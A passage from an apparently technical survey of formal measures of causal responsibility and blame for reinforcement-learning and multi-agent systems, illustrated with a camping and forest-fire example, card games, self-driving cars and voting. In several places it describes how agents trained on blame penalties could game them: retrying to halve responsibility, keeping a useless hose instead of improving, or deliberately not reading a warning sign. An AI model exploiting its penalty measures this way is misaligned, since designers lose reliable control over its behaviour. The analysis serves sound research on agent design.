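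They also asked why a player loses a point in Pong if the paddle does not move. The method picked out the ball's movement in the last few frames. Fatemi and Gowda report that frame 50 was already too late to save the point, but that the change from frame 50 to frame 51 was a sufficient cause, meaning one that brings grit to 1. If frame 50 was already too late, grit should have been 1 by then, so the learned estimate was probably a frame behind.

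The Pong result also shows a problem with using grit to assign blame. The method attributes the lost point to the ball, not to the player who failed to move. An action contributes only when it changes, so a player who doesn't move the paddle contributes nothing. An agent that watches its campfire grow until nobody can put it out would escape blame in the same way. Under the timing score, that agent would be to blame because it could have delayed the fire.

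The measures also disagree about the pyromaniac. The fire is certain from the start, so its grit is already 1 and the agent's unsafe camp cannot raise it. Adding a deadline helps here too, because the grit of a fire within ten steps is 0.65 before the agent acts and 1 after the agent burns the forest.

### Comparing an action with the average

Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente (2021), in *Did I Do That?*, wanted agents to recognise which changes in their surroundings they control, so that designers could reward them for exploring new ways to control things. Asking whether some other action would have produced a different result is too broad a test, because an agent that left a nearby box alone would count as controlling it merely because it could have pushed it. Comparing each action with doing nothing does not work either, because doing nothing can also have consequences, such as getting hurt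 by a nearby bomb.

Psychologists have found that people's judgements of cause depend on what is normal. Corcoll and colleagues therefore take the average result of all the available actions as normal and define

controlled effect = actual effect − average effect,

where the effect is the change from one observation to the next.

In the bomb example, the agent loses health if it moves left or stands still, but not if it moves right. Corcoll and colleagues conclude that an agent that stands still is to blame for its injury, and that one that moves right controls only its own position. But if these are the only three actions and the injury takes away one point, the formula gives an average effect of −2/3. Standing still then has a controlled effect of −1/3 and moving right has one of +2/3, so an agent that moves right also gets credit for avoiding the injury.

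Their Controlled Effect Network learns this subtraction from experience. One branch receives only the observation, and the other also receives the action. Training penalises both errors in the sum of the two branches and errors in the first branch alone. The first branch therefore learns the average effect, and the second learns what the action adds.

In one test, the agent shared a small grid world with a spider that moved at random. The network trained on 500,000 steps of random behaviour and then had to mark the pixels the agent controlled. It marked the agent but not the spider. A rival method that learned to infer the agent's action from the images got the action right 88% of the time but could not mark the correct pixels. In other tests, the network identified boxes the agent pushed and distant lights it switched on as controlled by the agent.

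In the camping example, the chance of a fire at the present step is 1 if the agent camps unsafely and 0.1 if it camps safely or stays at home. The average over the three actions is 0.4, so unsafe camping has a controlled effect of 0.6. But the network learns this average from the actions in its data, so the result depends on how often the agent takes each action. If the agent camps unsafely 90% of the time, this becomes its normal behavior, so the average rises to 0.91 and the controlled effect of unsafe camping falls to 0.09.

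The average also makes omissions matter less. Suppose the agent has 20 possible actions, one of which is calling the ranger, which cuts the pyromaniac's chance of striking to 0.01. The average chance across the 20 actions is 0.0955, so failing to call has a controlled effect of only 0.0045, compared with a timing score of 0.91 for the same failure. This lower score is more reasonable for an ordinary camper but far too low for a fire warden.

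Corcoll and colleagues' measure differs most clearly from the timing score when effects are delayed. When the agent shows the pyromaniac a short cut, the forest looks the same at the next step, so their measure shows no controlled effect on the forest, but the timing score for the pyromaniac's arrival is 0.95.

### Risk that a safer action would have avoided

An agent can also behave badly without causing harm, as when a driver pulls out without looking and nobody happens to be coming. CARGO assigns responsibility for this kind of risk. Teng and colleagues designed it for self-driving cars merging from a ramp into traffic that includes human drivers.

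For each action a car could take, a model generates a number of possible futures and a second model predicts a penalty for each, based on collisions and near misses. CARGO averages only the worst futures to obtain the tail risk. Suppose it generates 20 futures and averages the worst two. An action with a penalty of 10 in two futures and 0 in the others has a tail risk of 10. An action with a penalty of 1 in every future has the same ordinary average but a tail risk of only 1. Tail risk suits driving because the worst accidents are rare.

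The car's responsibility is the tail risk of its actual action minus the expected tail risk under a safer reference policy. A negative difference counts as 0. CARGO calculates this separately for every vehicle the car may affect, so reducing the risk to one driver cannot make up for endangering another. It weights the results by the car's estimated influence on each vehicle and averages them over time.

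The reference policy starts from the car's present policy and shifts probability towards safer actions. It multiplies the probability of each action by e^(−*bρ*), where *ρ* is the tail risk and *b* controls the size of the shift, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The standard therefore depends on the car's habits, and a car that usually takes the riskier action receives less blame for taking it. Suppose accelerating has a tail risk of 2, braking has one of 0.5, and *b* is 1. If the car normally accelerates 80% of the time, the reference policy accelerates 47% of the time and has an expected risk of 1.21, so the responsibility for accelerating is 2 − 1.21 = 0.79. If the car normally accelerates 99% of the time, the reference policy still accelerates 96% of the time, and the responsibility falls to 0.06.

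Teng and colleagues tested CARGO in a driving simulator at three traffic densities. In the heaviest traffic, it raised the success rate by 66.04% and reduced the crash rate by 56.23%, compared with the best rival on each measure. These figures are for the whole system, which also rewards cooperation and checks each policy change for safety, so they don't show how much the responsibility measure contributed.

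Surprisingly, focusing on the worst cases assigns no responsibility to the agent that burns the forest in the pyromaniac example, even though its timing score is 1. Suppose a fire costs 1 and we average the cost over the worst 10% of futures. If the agent burns the forest, every future has an immediate fire, so the tail risk is 1. If it camps safely, the pyromaniac strikes immediately in 10% of futures, so the tail risk is also 1. If we averaged over all futures instead, some difference between burning and camping would remain, because CARGO discounts later costs.

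### Separating the agent's choices from luck

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, study how to identify which of an agent's actions produced a reward. Their method takes a finished run, replaces the actions at some steps with actions from a baseline policy, and replays it. When the state and action at a step match the original run, the replay keeps what actually happened next. Otherwise it draws a new result at random. The joint contribution of the replaced actions is the total reward in the original run minus the total reward in the replay.

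The method divides this contribution among the actions using Shapley values, a rule from cooperative game theory. Each action's credit is the amount that replacing it adds to the difference from the actual total, averaged over every order in which the actions could be replaced. The credits add up to the difference between the actual total and the total with every action replaced.

Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which the first action selects either a skill branch or a luck branch. On the skill branch, the right final action earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. Suppose that the baseline chooses at random and that a run on the skill branch earned 1.

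| Actions replaced | Average total in the replay | Joint contribution |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Final | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If we replace the first action and then the final one, each adds 0.25. In the other order, the final action adds 0.5 and the first adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, the first action gets a credit of 0.125 and the final action gets 0.375.

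On the luck branch, the final action gets no credit if the coin toss comes before it. The first action gets 0.25 after a win and −0.25 after a loss, which averages 0. Li and colleagues say that the first action deserves more credit on the skill branch, and on average their method assigns it more there. But in a single run, choosing luck and winning earns more credit than choosing skill and playing correctly.

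In the main experiment on this task, each episode had 100 steps, and only the first and last actions could matter. They trained 50 agents per condition with the new method and with ten others. Without added noise, several of the other methods did as well or better. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward, the new method succeeded most often. It simulated twice as many steps per episode but needed at most a quarter as many episodes.

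The credits depend on the baseline. In a second task, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, which took 13 steps. When the baseline was random behaviour, nearly every step received similar credit, because one mistake could ruin the attempt. When the baseline was a policy that walked straight towards the goal but ignored walls, the steps after the door received almost no credit, because that policy would have taken them anyway. A designer who uses this method to assign blame therefore has to choose the baseline behaviour, just as accounts of harm require a choice of default action.

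Li and colleagues prove that training on these credits leaves the best policy unchanged. That helps when the agent has the right reward, but Herlau wanted to change the best policy. Under the original camping rewards, an agent trained on the credits would still learn to burn the forest, perhaps faster. The penalty for the fire is the same in the actual run and the replay, so it contributes nothing to the difference. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent's fire would account for about 8 of the 100 points, because the pyromaniac's fire would have come later, whereas its timing score is 1.

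With replays, an agent can also get blamed for someone else's act. Suppose the pyromaniac strikes at a step where the agent chooses between reading and sleeping. The choice doesn't affect him. But if the replay changes it, the method draws a new result for the step, and the pyromaniac then has only a 10% chance of striking. With a random baseline, the agent's choice gets 1 − (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.45 of the blame for the fire. In runs where he doesn't strike, the choice gets a credit of 0.05, so the average over all runs is 0. That average is good enough for learning, but not for judging a single occasion. The timing score for reading instead of sleeping would be 0.

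### Control over the outcome or over its cause

The table compares what each measure requires and produces. The last column shows each measure's result for the case where the agent burns the forest before the pyromaniac can.

| Measure | What it requires | What it produces | Result for the fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing score | Learned waiting times and a guess for what follows the episode | A score for each cause | 1 |
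| Probability by a deadline | Transition probabilities or simulations, and a deadline | An increase in probability | 0.35 for ten steps |
| Probability-raising causes | Transition probabilities or samples | Sets of states | No cause |
| Grit | Recorded runs that include the full state | A contribution for each variable | 0 |
| Controlled effect | Observations and actions | A change in each part of the observation | 0.6 for three equally likely actions |
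| CARGO | Predicted futures, their costs and a reference policy | An amount of avoidable risk | 0 for the worst 10% of futures |
| Counterfactual Shapley value | A finished run, a way to replay it and a baseline policy | A credit for each action | 0 without a discount |

This comparison favours the timing score, because Herlau applies it to the causes of the fire, not to the fire itself. Grit can also be applied to the causes. Before the agent acts, the grit of its own unsafe camping is 0, because the agent can camp somewhere else. Afterwards the grit is 1, so the agent takes full blame for its own act. The pyromaniac's act has a grit of 1 whatever the agent does, so the agent takes no blame for it. Grit therefore gives the right answers in the camping example without using waiting times, if the agent tests for causes first.

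Timing matters when the agent can hasten a cause but cannot prevent it. If the pyromaniac is certain to arrive, showing him a shortcut does not change the grit of his arrival, but it may give the rangers 95 fewer steps to catch him.

Using grit instead of waiting times would still require a guess about what happens after the episode. Without that guess, burning the forest would seem to prevent the pyromaniac's act. The grit of that act would then appear to rise from 0 before the agent chose a site to 1 when it camped safely, so the agent would again take the blame for the pyromaniac's fire.

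## Dividing responsibility among several agents

In the camping example, a designer only has to decide how much one learning agent is to blame. When several learning agents bring about an outcome together, the designer must also decide how to divide the blame among them. A list of causes isn't enough to decide this, because one cause may include actions by several agents, and one agent may act many times in a run.

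### From causes to degrees

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility applies to single events. Natasha Alechina, Halpern and Brian Logan extended it to agents, and Triantafyllou and colleagues adapted it to sequences of decisions. For a cause and its contingency, let *k* be the total number of actions in the two together, and *m* the number of the agent's own actions in the cause. The agent's degree of responsibility is the largest value of *m*/*k* across all causes, or 0 if it took part in no cause.

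As before, if two agents both light fires, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 in a dry forest, where either fire is enough to burn it down, and 1 in a wetter forest, where both fires are needed.

The formula gives an odd result for the assassin who poisons the victim's water and would have tried again if the first attempt had not happened. The second attempt adds one of the assassin's own actions to the contingency, so *k* is 2 and the degree of responsibility is 1/2. An assassin who would have given up after one chance has a degree of 1. The more determined assassin is therefore half as responsible, and a learning agent could halve its penalty by adopting a policy of trying again.

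Triantafyllou and colleagues also object that the formula looks only at the cause that gives the largest value. An agent that takes part in many causes has more power over the outcome than one that takes part in a single cause, and the degree should reflect this. Their replacement changes both features:

degree = Σ *b* · *m*/(*k* − *w*) ÷ Σ *b*.

Here *w* is the number of the agent's own actions in the contingency, so an agent can no longer reduce its degree by planning further attempts. Both assassins now score 1. The sums run over every combination of a cause, a contingency and a set of alternative actions that would have changed the outcome, and *b* is the weight of each combination.

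### The Goofspiel experiment

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested these ideas on Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes. Each player starts with the cards from 1 to *N*. In each round, a prize card turns up and each player plays one card at the same time. In their version, two agents play as a team against two opponents, and the team with the higher total wins points equal to the prize card's value.

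In one game, each of the four players had five cards and always matched the prize, so the game ended in a 0–0 draw. Triantafyllou and colleagues list 19 combinations of cause, contingency and alternative actions that explain why the agents did not win. Applying the formulas to that list gives the following degrees of responsibility.

| Method | Agent 0 | Agent 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest *m*/*k* | 1 | 0.50 |
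| Average over causes | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Average that also counts each set of alternative actions | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Average that also counts each contingency | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| The same, weighted by the points the team would have gained | 0.29 | 0.66 |

Agent 0 could have won the game by playing a 1 or a 2 in the first round instead of a 5, with no other change. Agent 1 had three better cards for the first round, but each would have won only with another change later, usually by agent 1 itself. The first method therefore makes agent 0 twice as responsible as agent 1, and the last makes it less than half as responsible. The designer has to choose the weights, and that choice determines which agent gets more of the blame.

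The main experiment used a sample of 250 games that the agents had failed to win, 50 for each hand size from four to eight cards. It tested whether the but-for test and the modified HP definition satisfy two properties that the paper's own information-state definition satisfies. These properties require unchanged information for every action in a cause and nothing unnecessary in the cause and contingency together.

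With six cards, the two agents take 12 actions between them. In at least half of those games, the modified HP definition included two or more actions in causes when they belonged in contingencies, and the but-for test did this with three or more. Most of the games had at least 13 causes, and the modified definition typically produced four or more causes that violated the second property.

Correcting these violations changed the two agents' degrees by a total of 50 to 112 percentage points, depending on the method. For each method, this is the change in the most affected game, not the typical change. The method that takes the largest *m*/*k* was affected most by violations of the first property. Violations of the second changed its results in only one of 250 games.

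The experiment shows that the choice of definition matters in an ordinary game as well as in hypothetical cases about assassins. It can't establish which definition is right, because Triantafyllou and colleagues proposed both properties themselves.

### Blame for average performance

A team can also do badly on average without any single disaster to explain. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021), divide the blame for this kind of failure among the agents. The amount they divide is the difference between the expected return of the best joint policy and that of the policy the agents actually follow. They also calculate how much any group of agents could have gained by changing its own policies while the other agents kept theirs.

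They compare several ways to turn these gains into blame:

- **Marginal contribution** blames each agent for what it could have gained alone.
- **The Shapley value**, here applied to agents instead of actions, averages the extra gain that each agent brings to a group over every order of joining.
- **The Banzhaf index** also averages the extra gain, but gives equal weight to every group the agent could join.
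- **Max-efficient rationality** hands out as much blame as it can without blaming any group for more than that group could have gained.

The study judges these methods by several properties. Efficiency requires the total blame to equal the loss, and validity requires only that it not exceed the loss. Rationality applies the same limit to every group. Symmetry gives equal blame to agents that contribute equally, and invariance gives none to an agent that contributes nothing. Contribution monotonicity requires an agent's blame to depend only on the extra gains it brings to groups and never to fall when those gains rise. Performance monotonicity forbids raising an agent's blame when it switches to a policy that does at least as well, given what the others do.

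| Method | Satisfies | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | Symmetry, invariance, both kinds of monotonicity | Efficiency, validity |
| Shapley value | Efficiency, validity, symmetry, invariance, contribution monotonicity | Rationality, performance monotonicity |
| Banzhaf index | Symmetry, invariance, contribution monotonicity | Efficiency, rationality, performance monotonicity, sometimes validity |
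| Max-efficient rationality | Validity, rationality, invariance | Efficiency |

An invented example shows how the Shapley value can punish improvement. Two robots are fighting a forest fire. They would save 10 hectares if robot 1 held the hose and robot 2 opened the tap. Robot 1 holds the hose, but robot 2 never opens the tap, so they save nothing. Robot 1 could save 1 hectare with a bucket, and robot 2 could save all 10 by opening the tap. The Shapley value gives robot 1 a blame of 0.5 and robot 2 a blame of 9.5.

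Now robot 1 picks up the bucket and saves 1 hectare. Neither robot can improve on this alone, but together they could save 9 more, so each gets a blame of 4.5. Robot 1's blame has risen ninefold even though it improved the outcome. An agent trained to minimize this measure would therefore learn to keep holding the dry hose instead of picking up the bucket.

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method satisfies efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity together. The robot example shows why if the bucket leaks and saves nothing. When robot 1 has the hose, it cannot add to any group's gain, so invariance gives it a blame of 0. When it has the leaking bucket, the robots are in the same position, so symmetry and efficiency give each a blame of 5. But the team saves nothing in either case, so performance monotonicity requires robot 1's blame to be the same in both.

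One could reasonably give up performance monotonicity. A robot that stands ready with the hose behaves better than one with a leaking bucket, even if its partner's failure makes the results equal. Triantafyllou and colleagues instead weaken both performance monotonicity and efficiency. Under their method, average participation, the total blame equals the average gain available to the different groups, which is usually less than the whole loss.

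They also consider how to assign blame when the agents' policies are uncertain. Their rule, which they name after the jurist William Blackstone, is that uncertainty must never increase an agent's blame. In their simulations, the methods that distributed more blame were typically less robust to this uncertainty.

### Sharing out a probability

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* applies the Shapley value to the probability of a bad outcome. In its main example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow. If neither brakes, they collide. When braking, car 1 fails to stop 20% of the time and car 2 fails to stop 60% of the time.

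The method measures a group's influence by fixing its cars' strategies and letting the other cars do whatever makes a crash least likely. If neither car brakes, the values are as follows.

| Cars whose strategy we fix | Lowest chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12 |
| Car 1 | 0.60 |
| Car 2 | 0.20 |
| Both | 1 |

Adding car 1 first raises the chance of preventing the crash by 0.80, and adding it second raises it by 0.48, so its share is the average, 0.64. Car 2's share is 0.24 by the same calculation. Car 1 is more responsible because its brakes work better, so it gave up a better chance of preventing the crash. The shares add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the chance that both cars would have skidded into the junction even if they had braked, and nobody is responsible for that.

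These shares depend on the cars' strategies, not on what happened afterwards. If car 1 drives on while car 2 brakes, car 1's share is 0.48 whether or not car 2 manages to stop. This makes the measure suitable for agents that plan ahead, but a court would also want to consider whether there was a crash.

The same work studies agents that each maximise their expected reward minus a penalty proportional to their own responsibility. It looks for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. For outcomes that amount to reaching or avoiding certain states, the paper argues that a program can find such equilibria using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Its numerical example is unreliable because the formulas there give both cars a responsibility of 0 when neither brakes, whereas the definition gives 0.64 and 0.24.

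We can work out a simpler case from the definition. Suppose that driving on saves each car 1 point, that the penalty for a full share of responsibility is 10 points, and that the cars don't count the crash itself as a loss. Car 1 would lose 4.8 points by driving on if car 2 brakes and 6.4 if it doesn't, so car 1 brakes either way. When car 1 brakes, car 2's share for driving on is 0.08. Its penalty is therefore 0.8 points, less than the 1 point it saves, so car 2 drives on.

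The chance of a crash in this equilibrium is 20%, compared with 12% if both cars brake. The car with the worse brakes doesn't use them, because its braking makes so little difference. To make it brake, the designer would have to raise the penalty above 12.5 or improve the brakes.

### Agents that move at the same time

*Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, 2026) separates what an agent did from what it could have prevented. In its model, all the agents choose their moves at each step without seeing the others' choices. Its definitions of responsibility apply to groups as well as individuals, and are yes-or-no instead of numerical.

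To find causes, Karimian and colleagues replace some of the agents' moves with waiting and look for the smallest sets of moves that would still have produced the outcome. If two agents light fires in a dry forest at the same moment, each fire is enough on its own, so each act is a separate cause. In a wetter forest, where both fires are needed, the two acts together are one cause. The modified HP definition, which looks for changes that would have prevented the fire, gives the opposite result in each case.

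A group has causal responsibility if all its members made moves that belong to the same chain of causes. It has passive strategic responsibility if it could have prevented the outcome by following a different strategy while everyone else kept theirs. Combined responsibility requires both.

In the main example, two killers each put half of a lethal dose into a drink, and an innocent waiter serves it. A guard could have stepped in but did nothing. If the waiter had not served the drink, the second killer would have done so.

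| Group | Causal | Passive strategic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two killers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The waiter | Yes | No | No |
| The guard | No | Yes | No |

These results seem right for the killers and the waiter. The guard's case depends on whether stepping in was part of the job, and the definitions don't take duties into account.

The definition of passive responsibility allows a group to include unnecessary members. The waiter and the two killers could have prevented the attempt together, and all three contributed to it, so the group of three also has combined responsibility. Karimian and colleagues suggest considering only the smallest groups, which removes the waiter. This restriction also separates the killers, since either could have prevented the attempt by adding no poison.

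A more serious problem arises when two agents set fire to a dry forest at the same time. Neither could have saved the forest alone, so neither has passive responsibility. Together they could have saved it, but their acts belong to separate causal chains, so they don't have causal responsibility as a group. Neither the individual agents nor the group therefore has combined responsibility, and a designer who penalised only combined responsibility would penalise neither agent.

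### Outcomes for which nobody is responsible

Some decision procedures regularly produce such gaps. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, treat an agent as responsible for a harm if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did. This condition is stricter than passive responsibility, which holds the others' strategies fixed.

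In one example, three factories stand between three lakes. Factory 1 must dump its waste into lake A or B, factory 2 into B or C, and factory 3 into A or C. The fish in a lake die if two factories dump waste in it. If the factories choose at the same time, none of them can guarantee that all the fish survive, so no factory is ever responsible.

If the factories choose in order, six of the eight outcomes are harmful. In two of these, factory 3, which chooses last, could have saved the fish and is responsible. In the other four, factories 1 and 2 have already made the harm inevitable, but neither could have guaranteed a good result, because that depended on factory 3. Mohsen and Naumov call these four outcomes the responsibility gap.

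One could object that factory 2 removed the last chance of a good result. A different concept, responsibility for seeing to the harm, captures this. When agents act in turn, at most one of them can remove the last chance, so no more than one agent is ever responsible in this sense.

Mohsen and Naumov propose redistributing control. If one company owns factories 2 and 3, it can always save the fish by responding to factory 1's choice, so it is responsible whenever they die. Giving one company factories 1 and 2 instead does not close the responsibility gap.

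Mohsen and Naumov extend the idea to peer *k*-oversight, where at least *k* agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. With two responsible agents, each can stop the harm if the other makes a mistake or goes rogue. They prove that if any redistribution of control achieves *k*-oversight, one with only *k* agents does too. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds such a redistribution or shows that none exists. The result is useful for designing a system, but it assumes that the whole decision procedure is known, including every possible sequence of choices. It also doesn't cover whether two AI agents trained in the same way would make the same mistake.

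### The methods compared on one vote

Mohsen and Naumov mention a vote in which three agents all choose to kill a cat. We can compare the methods using a vote of the same form. Three software agents manage a campsite and vote in secret on whether to allow campfires in dry weather. Two yes votes are enough to allow them. All three vote yes, and the forest burns down, which counts as a loss of 1.

| Method | Each agent | Total |
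|---|---|---|
| Timing-based blame, with the older HP definitions | 1 | 3 |
| Largest *m*/*k* | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Average over causes | 1/3 | 1 |
| Marginal contribution | 0 | 0 |
| Max-efficient rationality | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Average participation | About 0.19 | About 0.57 |
| Combined responsibility | None alone, but every pair | No number |
| Strategy to prevent the harm whatever the others do | Not responsible | No number |

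Herlau's method gives each agent the full penalty because each vote is a cause under the older definitions and each agent could have delayed its yes vote. Marginal contribution assigns no blame because no agent could have changed the result alone. Both versions of the Shapley value, for average performance and for probabilities, give each agent 1/3.

The Banzhaf index assigns more total blame than there was loss. An agent that switches its vote changes the outcome only if exactly one of the other two also switches, which happens in two of the four groups it could join. Each agent therefore gets 1/2, so the three together get 3/2 for a loss of 1.

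Mohsen and Naumov note that most people would hold all three agents responsible. All three are also responsible under best-effort responsibility, another concept in the literature, because voting no was each agent's best way to prevent the harm. This concept makes sense only when all agents act once and at the same time.

If the agents vote in turn, we can close the gap by redistributing the votes between two of them. Agent 1 casts the first vote. If it votes no, it also casts the second, and otherwise agent 2 does. Agent 2 always casts the third. Either agent can now prevent a fire whatever the other does, so both are responsible if there is a fire. But this is no longer a majority vote among the three agents, because agents 1 and 2 each have a veto and the third agent doesn't vote.

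### Whether the shares must add up to one

Several of these methods let the total responsibility vary by design. Triantafyllou and colleagues say that degrees of responsibility need not sum to 1. With the four weightings they tested, the total can't exceed 1, because each fraction divides the number of the agent's actions by a number at least as large as the size of the cause. The total falls below 1 when a contingency requires changes by other agents. For the drawn card game, it is about 0.95.

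A fixed total makes sense when there is a fixed amount to divide, such as a bill for damage to the forest. Even then, the total should equal the avoidable part of the harm, as it does for the two cars, unless someone has agreed to pay for the unavoidable part as well.

Fixing the total also hides a distinction that matters for blame. The Shapley value gives each agent 1/2 both in the dry forest, where either of two fires is enough, and in the wetter forest, where each agent could have prevented the fire alone. The average over causes also fails to distinguish the two forests, but the largest *m*/*k* does distinguish them.

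The difference matters if the shares are used as penalties in training. Suppose a forest burns only if ten agents all light fires, lighting one is worth 20 points to each agent, and the forest is worth 100. Any one of them could save the forest by giving up 20 points. With Shapley shares, each agent loses only 10 points for the fire, so all ten light one. With a degree of 1 each, every agent would lose 100 points and so have a good reason not to light a fire, although the penalties for a fire would total 1,000 points, ten times the value of the forest.

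## Knowledge, cost and intention in judging blame

The methods for dividing responsibility are based mainly on what each agent did and could have done. People judging blame also consider what the agent knew and what it was trying to do. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) draw five considerations from psychological theories of blame: whether the agent acted deliberately, acted freely, foresaw or should have foreseen the outcome, could have prevented it, and had a duty to prevent it.

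Herlau's timing score measures only the agent's ability to prevent or delay a harm. An agent that camps at the unsafe site scores 1 for its own act whether or not it knew the forest was dry. The effort of reaching the safe site affects the agent's reward, and so its choice, but not its blame. Herlau accepts that this notion of blame is rudimentary and suggests intention as an obvious subject for future work.

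### The camper who does not know that the forest is dry

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define a degree of blameworthiness that depends on both knowledge and cost. It starts from the agent's beliefs before it acts, in the form of a probability for each way the world might be. For an action *a*, an alternative *a*′ and a bad outcome, let δ be how much more likely *a* makes the outcome than *a*′ does, or 0 if *a* does not make it more likely. The blameworthiness of *a* relative to *a*′ is

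δ × (*N* − extra cost of *a*′) / *N*.

The extra cost is how much more *a*′ costs the agent than *a*, or 0 if *a*′ costs no more. *N* is a number larger than the cost of any action, and the larger it is, the less cost matters. The agent's blameworthiness for the outcome is the highest value that any alternative gives.

The cost term deals with cases like Bob's, in which he could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob's inaction raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but we don't usually blame people for not sacrificing themselves to save someone else.

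Now suppose a fire at the unsafe site is certain to burn the forest down if the forest is dry and can't if it is damp. The camper gets 10 points less for choosing the safe site than for choosing the unsafe one, as in Herlau's rewards, and *N* is 100.

| What the camper believes | Chance of a forest fire after unsafe camping | Chance after safe camping | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forest has a 10% chance of being dry | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 |
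| The forest is dry | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| The forest is dry, and a pyromaniac will burn it with probability 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| The forest is dry, and a pyromaniac is certain to burn it | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The camper who thinks the forest is probably damp is a tenth as blameworthy as the one who knows it is dry. If we give cost more weight by setting *N* to 25, their degrees of blameworthiness fall to 0.06 and 0.6, respectively.

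These values do not depend on what happens next. A camper who takes the 10% risk is just as blameworthy if the forest turns out to be damp as if it burns down. For moral responsibility, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also require that the act caused the outcome, but they leave open how to combine causation, blameworthiness and intention. They cite experiments by the psychologist Fiery Cushman, who found that people judge how wrong an act was mainly by the agent's state of mind, but also consider the result when deciding on punishment.

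Blameworthiness also applies to one outcome at a time. Suppose that six people will die if an agent does nothing, and that pulling a lever, at no cost, would give one of them an 80% chance of survival but could not help the others. An agent that does nothing has a blameworthiness of 0.8 for that person's death and 0 for each of the other five.

### Ignorance as an excuse

An agent's own beliefs are sometimes the wrong basis for judging blame. A drunk driver may believe an accident is unlikely, and a doctor may prescribe a drug without reading the warning that it is dangerous for patients with a heart condition. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge the doctor by the probabilities he would have assigned if he had read the warning. Their formula works with whichever probabilities we consider appropriate.

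This choice has practical consequences if a designer uses the formula to set penalties. Suppose the forest is dry on 10% of days, and a free sign at the entrance shows whether it is dry. An agent that reads the sign camps safely on dry days and unsafely on the others, and earns 19 points on average. Judged by its own beliefs, an agent that ignores the sign and always camps unsafely has a blameworthiness of only 0.09, so it loses 9 points when the forest burns and earns 19.1 on average. The agent would therefore learn not to read the sign. If we instead judge it by what it would have believed after reading the sign, the penalty rises to 90 points and its average falls to 11, which makes reading the sign much better.

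Discounting for cost creates a different problem in training, because the agent's reward already includes the cost. Suppose the agent knows the forest is dry, the full penalty for a fire is 100 points and the safe site costs *c* points more than the unsafe one. With the full penalty, the agent burns the forest only if *c* is above 100. With *N* at 100, the discount reduces the penalty to 100 − *c*, so the agent burns the forest whenever *c* is above 50. Herlau's decision to leave cost out of blame is therefore sensible for training. The discount makes more sense when we judge an act afterwards and no longer want to influence it.

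### When the outcome seems certain

The formula assigns the agent no blame in the last row of the table, the case Herlau set out to solve. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept a similar result in an example by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Jones poisons Smith, unaware that a man called Black would otherwise have persuaded Jones to shoot Smith. If we set the probability that Black would have succeeded to 1, Jones's blameworthiness for the death is 0, although he caused and intended it.

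Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply that certainty about such things is rarely reasonable. But near-certainty excuses an agent almost as much as certainty does. A camper who thinks that a pyromaniac will burn the forest with probability 0.99 has a blameworthiness of only 0.009.

Every member of a group can have low blameworthiness in the same way. If each of many fishermen justifiably believes that the others will overfish, none expects his own catch to matter, and each has very little blameworthiness for the collapse of the stocks. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this disconcerting. They suggest treating the fishermen as a single agent, whose blameworthiness would be close to 1, and then dividing the blame among them, perhaps with Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility. This would not work for the camper, who is not acting together with the pyromaniac.

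### Testing for intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention by what an agent would do if an outcome would happen without its action. They assume that the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is the agent's own measure of how good the results are. We then suppose that some of the action's outcomes would happen whatever the agent did. If this makes some alternative at least as good as the chosen action, and no smaller set of outcomes has the same effect, the agent acted in order to affect those outcomes.

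The agent learns to burn the forest under Herlau's original rewards, which include 20 points for the easy, unsafe site. The table shows its total reward for each choice.

| What we guarantee | Unsafe camping | Safe camping | No camping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −80 | −90 | −100 |
| The forest burns | −80 | −90 | −100 |
| The agent gets the 20 points for an easy site | −80 | −80 | −80 |

If the forest were going to burn anyway, the agent would have no reason to change its mind, so it did not camp there in order to burn the forest, and the fire was a side effect. If the agent were guaranteed the 20 points wherever it camped, it would have no reason to choose the unsafe site, so it intended to camp with little effort. An arsonist would have no reason to walk to the forest if it were going to burn anyway, so the arsonist did intend the fire.

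The definition refers to sets of outcomes because an agent may have more than one sufficient reason. Suppose Louis plants a bomb to kill Rufus and Sibella. Each death is worth 50 points to him, and the risk of jail takes away 20. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb for Sibella, and vice versa. Testing one death at a time would suggest that he intended neither. If both were going to die anyway, he would stay at home, so he intended both deaths.

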